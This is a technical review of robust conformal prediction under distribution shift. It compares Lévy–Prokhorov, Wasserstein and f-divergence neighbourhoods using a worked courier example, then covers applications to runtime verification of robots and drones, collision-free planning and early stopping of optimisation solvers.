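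Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, name this as a key limitation of f-divergence balls. It matters less when the scores vary smoothly and have no upper limit, because a small displacement creates no new values. But the divergence still depends on the size of the displacement relative to the spread. Moving normally distributed scores by one minute gives a KL divergence of 0.02 if their standard deviation is 5 minutes, but 50 if it is 0.1 minutes.

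### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

Aolaritei and colleagues use a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which has two parameters, a distance ε and a probability ρ. The ball contains every test distribution that can be obtained from the calibration distribution by moving a share ρ of the probability anywhere and the remaining scores by at most ε. For the courier firm, ε = 1 minute and ρ = 0.02 would allow 2% of deliveries to miss their estimates by any amount and the rest to be up to one minute further from theirs.

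To find the worst-case coverage of a threshold q, consider how a test score can end up above q. Either it belongs to the share ρ that can go anywhere, or it moved by at most ε and was already above q − ε. If F(t) is the probability of a calibration score of at most t, then

worst-case coverage = F(q − ε) − ρ, or 0 if this is negative.

The worst case moves every score up by ε, then takes a share ρ from the scores still below q and puts it above q. For coverage of at least 1 − α, F(q − ε) must be at least 1 − α + ρ, so

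worst-case quantile = Quantile(1 − α + ρ; P) + ε.

Setting ε = 0 gives the total variation formula from earlier, and setting ρ = 0 adds ε to the ordinary quantile. In the two-point example, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0 give the right threshold of 5.01 minutes.

With 1,000 calibration deliveries, ε = 1 minute, ρ = 0.02 and a 90% target, the rank is 1,001 × 0.92 = 920.9, rounded up to 921. The firm adds one minute to its 921st smallest error. The finite-sample correction of Aolaritei and colleagues uses the 922nd, one rank more than their theorem requires. The number of calibration scores needed depends on ρ, as in a total variation ball, but not on the distance ε.

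The user may know how far the inputs can move but not how far the scores can. Converting data to scores never increases an f-divergence, but it can increase a distance. If the score changes by at most k units per unit of movement in the data, a displacement of ε in the data becomes at most kε in the scores, and ρ stays the same. For example, if the courier firm's model adds 3 minutes per kilometre, recording distances wrongly by up to 100 metres changes the errors by at most 0.3 minutes. For a neural network, k is much harder to bound usefully.

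### Tests of the Lévy–Prokhorov ball

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet with a 90% coverage target and 30 random splits. They added uniform noise between −u and u to every pixel of the test images and replaced a share p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. They set ρ = p and ε = 2u.

| Noise u | Wrong labels p | Quantile level | Added to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
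| 0.25 | 1% | 91% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 92.5% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 95% | 2 |

The score is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for a label, so adding 2 to the threshold divides the minimum probability a label needs by about seven. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as u and p grew. The Lévy–Prokhorov sets kept their coverage, as did chi-square sets with a radius tuned separately for each case. The Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-square sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were significantly smaller on MNIST.

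The difference on MNIST comes from the choice of radius. Both methods include every label whose score is below a single threshold, so with equal thresholds their sets are identical. The chi-square sets were larger because their threshold was higher than the target required, and Aolaritei and colleagues say they found it hard to tune the radius precisely. The comparison also favours their method because they knew p and u. The estimated value of k was too loose, so they set ε = 2u, choosing the factor of 2 because it gave enough coverage in these tests.

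On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with a natural shift between camera locations, they tried values of ε up to 2 and of ρ up to 0.02. The pairs that gave exactly 90% coverage produced sets containing about 7 of the 182 possible labels. But they found these pairs using the test labels, and left estimating ε and ρ in advance to future work.

### Wasserstein distances

The Wasserstein distance W between two score distributions is the smallest average distance that the scores must move to turn one into the other. It equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions. W is 1 minute if all errors grow by one minute, or if a tenth of them grow by ten minutes and the rest stay the same.

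Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use W to bound the change in coverage at any threshold:

change in coverage ≤ √(2L·W),

where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. The reason is geometric. Suppose coverage at threshold t falls by Δ. At a slightly lower threshold t − x, calibration coverage is lower by at most Lx and test coverage is no higher than at t, so the gap is still at least Δ − Lx. The area between the two curves therefore contains a triangle of height Δ and width Δ/L. Its area, Δ²/(2L), is at most W, and solving for Δ gives the bound. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) applies the same bound to the coverage at each individual input.

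Suppose the courier firm's absolute errors have an exponential distribution with a 90% quantile of 12 minutes. Their mean is then 5.2 minutes and L is 0.19 per minute. If every error grows by one minute, the bound allows coverage to change by up to 62 percentage points, but coverage at the ordinary threshold falls by only 2.1 points. Part of the gap arises because L is the density near zero, which is ten times the density near 12 minutes.

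W depends on the scale of the scores. Measuring them in seconds instead of minutes makes W 60 times larger and L 60 times smaller, so the bound stays the same. Squaring the errors leaves every f-divergence and the prediction intervals unchanged, but the density of the squared errors is infinite at zero, so L is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Xu and colleagues normalise their distances before comparing data sets because the score scales differ.

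Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out that the bound of Xu and colleagues does not depend on α and is therefore loose for most target coverage levels. They instead show that the average change in coverage over all target levels between 0 and 1 is at most L·W. In the courier example, this bound is 19 percentage points and the true average change is 8.7 points. Coverage can still fall by much more than the average at the one level the user cares about.

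Correia and Louizos also have a version for classification that needs no test labels. The true label is unknown, but its score lies between the lowest and highest scores of all labels for that image. These extremes give an upper bound on how far the test scores can be from the calibration scores. The method then learns weights for the calibration data that make the bound as small as possible. The next table shows average coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The last column shows the results achievable with labelled test data.

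| Test set | Ordinary | Learned weights | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% (24) | 85.2% (38) | 90.0% (52) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% (3) | 92.7% (18) | 89.8% (11) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% (3) | 89.4% (72) | 89.9% (80) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% (3) | 74.7% (151) | 89.7% (339) |

The learned weights recovered much of the lost coverage using 300 calibration examples and 300 unlabelled test images. Estimated likelihood ratios did worse, with 48% coverage at severity 5. The learned weights do not guarantee coverage at any chosen level, and Correia and Louizos warn that using them can do harm when there is little or no shift. At severity 5, even the best achievable sets contain a third of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the main problem is the model.

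A user can also protect against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The worst-case distribution moves the scores just below the threshold to just above it, since these need to move the least. In the exponential example, protecting against every shift with W of at most 1 minute requires a threshold of about 27 minutes. A threshold of 13 minutes would be enough if all errors grew by one minute, but the ball also contains shifts that concentrate the whole displacement on about a tenth of the deliveries.

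### Bounding the loss without widening the sets

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, run conformal prediction at the ordinary target level and bound how much coverage it can lose, without choosing a radius.

The user gives each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example a higher weight for recent data, and the new example has weight 1. The threshold is the weighted (1 − α) quantile, with the new example's score set to infinity as in the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. Then

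loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

In any set of scores, those above the weighted (1 − α) quantile carry at most a share α of the total weight. If swapping did not change the distribution, the new score would therefore exceed the quantile with probability at most α. Each swap changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ, and the bound averages these changes.

If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. Suppose the courier firm has one calibration delivery from each of the last 100 days, and the distribution drifts by up to 0.001 a day. With equal weights, coverage can fall by up to about 10 percentage points. If the weights shrink by 5% for each day of age, coverage can fall by up to 3.7 points.

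The bound also holds when the distances are measured between score sequences instead of between the data. These distances can be much smaller, for instance if the drift affects only inputs that the model ignores. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted version stayed close to the target.

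This theorem covers gradual drift and dependent data, for which there may be no single calibration distribution to put a ball around, but its bound is looser in simple cases. If all calibration data come from one distribution and the test distribution is 0.05 away in total variation, coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points, while the theorem's bound with equal weights is almost 9.8 points.

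The user also can't compute the distances from the data, so the theorem alone does not guarantee 90% coverage under a shift. To get that guarantee, the user has to assume a limit on the coverage loss and raise the target by that amount, which again means choosing a radius. If there is no shift, the sets of Barber and colleagues have at least the target coverage without being widened for robustness.

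### Sets built from several environments

*Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) builds the neighbourhood around several training environments. It allows any test distribution within an f-divergence ρ of some mixture of these environments, and the user does not need to know the mixture. For example, a firm expanding to a new city could use the cities where it already operates as the environments, since they cover some of the variation the new city may bring.

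Let Fᵢ(t) be the coverage of threshold t in environment i. In any mixture of the environments, coverage is at least minᵢ Fᵢ(t). After a further shift of size ρ, it is at least g(minᵢ Fᵢ(t)), where g is the worst-case coverage function. Coverage therefore stays at or above 1 − α if every Fᵢ(t) is at least g⁻¹(1 − α). To get such a threshold, the user computes the quantile at level g⁻¹(1 − α) in each environment and takes the largest.

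Suppose again that signed errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the country. With ρ = 0, the threshold is 16.4 minutes, which covers 90% of country deliveries and 99.9% of city ones. City customers therefore get intervals twice as wide as they need. With a chi-square radius of 0.05, the threshold rises to 20.7 minutes.

Zou and Liu argue that pooling the environments and using one ball would not work. They calculate that if d environments have equal shares, each is at a KL divergence of log d from the pool, so a ball with a smaller radius would not protect even the training environments. The divergence is log d only if the environments do not overlap. It is smaller if they do, and zero if they are identical. Ten environments that do not overlap would need the same impractically large KL radius as the earlier example in which country deliveries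 made up a tenth of the data.

Their finite-sample guarantee can require a much higher level and a lot of data. To allow for sampling error, they require every estimated coverage curve to be within some margin of the true one, and they add this margin to the level. With two environments, 500 deliveries from each and ρ = 0, the best choice of margin raises the level from 90% to 98.6%. With a chi-square radius of 0.05, the firm needs about 2,500 deliveries per environment to get a finite threshold.

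The user can avoid most of this penalty by applying the ordinary correction of 1 + 1/m in each environment, where m is the number of calibration examples in that environment, and taking the largest of the resulting thresholds. The argument behind Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues works for each environment separately, and Jensen's inequality extends it to any fixed mixture. With 500 deliveries per environment and ρ = 0, the level is only 90.2%. At a chi-square radius of 0.05, 25 deliveries per environment are enough for a finite threshold.

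Zou and Liu tested their sets only on simulated data, where these sets kept their coverage and ordinary conformal sets did not. They say they did not use real data because they did not know how to set ρ for it.

Xu and colleagues compared a worst-case method for mixtures with their own method on six data sets about airfoil noise, traffic speed and influenza, with three to ten environments each. Their method reweights the calibration data for the change in inputs. To make the model's scores have similar distributions in all environments, it also adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the Wasserstein distances that remain after reweighting. Across target levels from 10% to 90%, its coverage differed from the target by 3.2 percentage points on average, and its sets were 37% smaller than those of the worst-case method.

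Those smaller sets guarantee only the target coverage minus the largest gap found in any training environment. When Xu and colleagues gave the worst-case method the same lower target, the average reduction in set size fell to 27%, with no reduction on one traffic data set and larger sets on the airfoil data. The penalty also increases the model's errors, so its sets are larger than ordinary ones.

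### Three shifts compared

Suppose again that the courier firm's absolute errors are exponential with a 90% quantile of 12 minutes, and that the firm knows their distribution exactly. Consider three possible shifts:

- Every error grows by one minute, for which a threshold of 13.0 minutes restores 90% coverage.
- A random 2% of deliveries arrive 60 to 61 minutes late, which requires 13.1 minutes.
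- Errors above 12 minutes become twice as common, by the same factor at every length, which requires 15.6 minutes.

The table shows the threshold in minutes that each neighbourhood gives when it is just large enough to contain the shift.

| Neighbourhood | Parameters | All errors grow | 2% very late | Misses double | No finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | ρ | 19.0 | 52 | 17.2 | too few calibration scores |
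| KL | ρ | 26.7 | 25.3 | 17.6 | too few calibration scores |
| Total variation | ρ | none | 13.2 | none | ρ ≥ α |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ε and ρ | 13.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 | ρ ≥ α |
| Wasserstein | average distance | 26.9 | 28.0 | 30.4 | never, if the mean error is finite |

The chi-square threshold is 52 minutes because errors of 60 to 61 minutes had a probability of about 1.7 in a million, so their likelihood ratio is more than 10,000. If the firm used a sample instead of the exact distribution, it would need about 23,000 calibration deliveries to get a finite threshold.

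The Lévy–Prokhorov ball does best here partly because the example sets its two parameters separately for each shift. The first shift uses ε = 1 minute and ρ = 0, the second uses ε = 0 and ρ = 0.02, and the third uses ε = 3.6 minutes and ρ = 0. A single ball with ε = 1 minute and ρ = 0.02 gives a threshold of 14.2 minutes, which protects against the first two shifts even if they happen together. If misses double instead, coverage at that threshold is only 87%.

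The result of a method based on several environments depends on what the firm has seen before. If misses had doubled in one earlier month, that month could serve as an environment, and a radius of zero would give the required 15.6 minutes. If the firm has only one environment, the method is the same as using an ordinary f-divergence ball.

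## Use on trajectories: runtime verification and planning, 2023 to 2026

Suppose the courier firm tests a delivery robot in a simulator and then sends it onto real streets. Two minutes into a trip, the firm wants to know whether the robot will finish safely. Engineers call this task predictive runtime verification. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applied the inflated level of Cauchois and colleagues to it. The calibration examples are complete simulated runs, and the ambiguity ball has to contain the distribution of runs on the street.

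Zhao and colleagues write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language that combines conditions on measured quantities with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. Each run has a margin for the requirement, which is positive if the run satisfies it and larger the further the run is from violating it.

For example, if the robot must always stay at least 1 metre from people, the margin is its smallest distance from a person during the run, minus 1 metre.

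### From whole runs to scores

Positions within a run depend on one another, so 2,000 runs with five predicted steps each provide 2,000 independent examples, not 10,000. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute one score per run, and the guarantee applies to the next run as a whole.

By the data-processing inequality, the distribution of a score shifts no more than the distribution of the runs. One radius for whole runs is therefore valid for every requirement, prediction model and prediction time.

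A radius for whole runs can be very large, however, because small changes at each step add up. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an F-16 must stay above 60 feet. Its altitude follows a fixed path plus independent normal noise at each of 106 time steps, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet at test time. The total variation distance is only 0.07 at a single step but about 0.74 for the whole run, so with an 80% target, any total variation ball that contains the shift gives an infinite threshold. The KL divergence for the whole run is 2.8, and a KL ball of that radius would need about 15 million calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the total variation distance between the score distributions, which was 0.142.

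Whole-run distances are not always this large. In their other example, a Franka robot arm carries a box from a random starting point in a square, and at test time the square shifts 1 centimetre along each axis. About 9.8% of the test starting points then lie outside the calibration square. The KL and chi-square divergences are therefore infinite, but the total variation distance between whole runs is only 0.098 if nothing else changes. A user who knew about the shift could set the radius without any test runs.

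### Direct and indirect verification

The direct method uses the predicted margin minus the actual margin as its score, so a high score means the prediction was too optimistic. The user takes the quantile of the calibration scores at the inflated level as the threshold and subtracts it from the new run's predicted margin. If the delivery robot has a predicted margin of 0.8 metres and the threshold is 0.5 metres, the lower bound on its margin is 0.3 metres, so the monitor gives the all-clear.

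This bound is no higher than the actual margin in at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. Zhao and colleagues take a positive bound to mean that the run satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − α, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that rate among runs with a positive bound. If 1 − α is 80%, the bound can be too high in up to 20 of 100 runs. If only 40 of the 100 have a positive bound, up to half of those could still violate the requirement.

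The direct method also doesn't reveal which part of a requirement is at risk. The indirect method computes a lower bound for every condition at every future time and then combines these bounds according to the formula. It has two variants:

- Variant I takes the largest error in the predicted position over all future times, after dividing each error by a typical error for that time. The threshold gives a region around each predicted position, and the user finds the worst value of each condition within the region.
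- Variant II applies the same idea to the margins of the individual conditions, which avoids the search for the worst position.

Taking the largest error across future times matters for robustness. An earlier method by Lindemann and colleagues instead divided the permitted failure rate equally among those times. In one of the arm experiments, with an 80% target and 13 future steps, this would allow each step a failure rate of only 0.015, and a total variation ball would need a radius below that. Zhao and colleagues estimated a radius of 0.076 for this experiment, which is too large for the earlier method.

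*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* extends both methods to groups of machines. Its logic adds operators for distance in a communication network. One example requirement is that a drone can always reach, within a limited communication time, some drone flying below 50 metres. The links depend only on the drones' positions, so a model that predicts the positions also predicts the network. The indirect scores now use the largest error over all drones as well as all times, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

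With ten drones, checking one run takes 0.09 seconds with the direct method and 0.19 seconds with variant II. Variant I takes 7.8 seconds because it searches for the worst position.

### The case studies

All the studies in the table use total variation and a target of 80%, and they compare two simulated environments without using a real machine.

| System | Change at test time | Radius ρ | Level | Calibration runs | Test-environment runs used to estimate ρ |
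|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | more noise | 0.142 | 94.2% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Robot arm, direct | start moves 1 cm each way | 0.051 | 85.1% | 1,500 | 800 |
| Robot arm, indirect | same | 0.076 | 87.6% | 1,500 | 800 |
| One drone in a swarm of 5 | reference speed 5.9, not 6 | 0.172 | 97.2% | 500 | 500 |
| Network of 5 drones | same | 0.140 | 94.0% | 500 | 500 |
| Network of 7 drones | same | 0.077 | 87.7% | 500 | 500 |
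| Network of 10 drones | same | 0.145 | 94.5% | 500 | 500 |

Each experiment was repeated 50 times. For the F-16 and the network of five drones, the direct method reached 80% coverage only at the robust level. The indirect methods covered more than necessary. On the F-16 they reached 80% even at the ordinary level, because they combine many separate worst cases.

A further test on five drones compared three prediction models at a target coverage of 70%. The total variation radius was 0.217, which raised the calibration level to 91.7%. The direct method covered 78% of runs with a recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. Each figure comes from the same experiment with 100 test runs and has a standard error of three to five percentage points, so 69% is compatible with the guarantee. Coverage with the convolutional network was about 23 points below the calibration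 level, roughly the largest loss possible within the ball, so a natural-looking shift can come close to the worst case for total variation. The indirect methods covered all 100 runs with every model.

### Why not recalibrate?

In all of these studies, the radius came from complete runs in the test environment. The researchers smoothed the scores from each environment into a density curve and took half the area between the two curves as the radius. Zhao and colleagues explain that they did this to validate the guarantee, and that in practice a user can treat the radius ρ as a tuning parameter. But a user who has such runs can use them as calibration data instead of estimating a radius.

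With 800 test runs from the robot arm and an 80% target, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 641st smallest test score as its threshold. Its coverage averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between samples, regardless of the size of the shift. The direct method's robust threshold is set at a level of 85.1% in the old environment. If the radius of 0.051 is large enough, its coverage in the new environment can be anywhere from 80% to about 90%. For the single drone, the range is 80% to 100%, while recalibrating on the 500 test runs would give 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

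Recalibration also avoids errors in estimating the radius. If scores are normally distributed and the smoothing has a standard width, two samples of 800 runs from the same environment give an estimated distance of about 0.04 on average, although the true distance is zero. The arm's estimate of 0.051 is therefore hard to distinguish from no shift. With 50 runs from each environment, the average estimate without a shift exceeds 0.1, which would needlessly raise the level from 80% to above 90%. Recalibrating on 50 runs gives about the right coverage on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points.

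The test runs in the drone experiments also came from the same 500 runs used to determine the radius, so the experiments don't show whether a radius estimated on one batch of runs is large enough for a later batch.

An estimate based on scores doesn't carry over to other requirements either. In the drone studies, the estimate ranged from 0.077 to 0.217, depending on the requirement, the size of the swarm and the prediction model. A user who has the recorded runs can compute new scores from them for any requirement.

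A radius is still useful if test runs are too dangerous to collect, if the user can derive the radius from a known change such as the 1-centimetre move, or if the environment may change again after recalibration.

### Planning with generated scores

A self-driving vehicle has to act on its predictions, and the behaviour of other traffic can change from one hour to the next. Rahaman and colleagues generate new calibration scores for the conditions the vehicle currently observes, so that the ball only has to cover the errors of the generator. Their method works as follows:

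1. Observe a quantity that describes the conditions. In the experiments this is the average sideways speed of the other vehicles over a short initial period.
2. Feed it to a diffusion model, a type of generative model, which produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions.
3. Compute the ordinary quantile C of the resulting scores and add a correction Δ for the difference between synthetic and real scores.
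4. Plan a path that stays clear of every position within the resulting distance of the predicted ones, and repeat at the next time step.

If the planner finds such a path at every step, the vehicle avoids collisions for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

For an f-divergence ball, Δ is the gap between the quantiles at the inflated and ordinary levels. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which raises the level by ρ and adds a distance ε, suits a generator whose scores are all slightly off. But the experiments used only the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any score can move and corresponds to a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0. They don't show how an f-divergence ball would have performed.

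The simulation has one controlled vehicle and two others in a two-lane corridor, and the target is 90%. In ten test environments, the other vehicles drove slightly faster than in the original calibration data and had different destinations. Rahaman and colleagues trained the generator on five of these environments and held out the other five.

When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and generated scores without a correction still led to some violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the prediction regions had poor coverage, so a low collision rate alone is weak evidence that the regions are valid. With the correction, coverage met the 90% target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments.

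Rahaman and colleagues obtained the correction both by estimating the distance from test data and by using a theoretical bound on the generator's error. That bound limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, however, so a few scores can still move much further than the rest. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is w, at most a share (w/ε)² of the scores must move by more than ε. With w = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this gives a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.04, so the user would have to raise the level as well as add a distance.

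Even the theoretical bound needs some real prediction errors to measure how well the generator performs. For conditions without any data, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar conditions, which requires the generator to be about as accurate in the new conditions as in the similar ones. A radius is easier to justify here than in the verification studies, because the user can't recalibrate on runs that don't exist yet.

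Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without generated scores and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. The simulated vehicle updates its controls every 125 milliseconds, so the planner may need faster hardware or scores generated in advance. The method doesn't yet handle shifts that the vehicle itself causes, such as when other drivers react to its plan.

### Stopping an optimisation solver early

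The run can also be a computation, such as a solver working on a mixed-integer optimisation problem. These problems involve whole-number decisions, such as which warehouses to open. A solver often finds the best solution early and spends most of its time proving that no better one exists. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) gives an example in which the solver found the optimum after 57 seconds but ran for almost 120.

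Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to predict how far the current solution is from the optimum, and stop the solver when the prediction falls below a threshold. For each calibration problem, they record the lowest prediction made before the solver found a solution within 0.1% of the optimum. Any threshold below that value would not have stopped the solver too early on that problem. With 100 calibration problems and a 95% target, they use the fifth-smallest recorded value as the threshold.

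This method took 66 to 95% less time than the commercial solver Gurobi on five families of problems and 8% less on a sixth. Both ran on a single thread without Gurobi's usual simplification step, so the savings may differ in ordinary use.

If new problems differ from the calibration problems by ρ in total variation, the probability of a solution within 0.1% is still at least 1 − α − ρ. Clarke and Stellato prove this bound but do not raise the target level to offset the loss of ρ. A user could offset it by aiming for 95% plus ρ. This works for ρ up to 0.04 with 100 calibration problems, and up to about 0.015 for the family on switching power lines, which has only 28. For larger ρ, the solver never stops early, so it takes longer but loses no accuracy.

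Clarke and Stellato did not test the method under distribution shift. Moving to a faster computer could cause a shift, because the network uses the elapsed time as an input. To recalibrate, the user only has to let the solver finish on some new problems. Nineteen are enough for a 95% target, which takes just over three hours at the experiments' limit of 600 seconds per problem.
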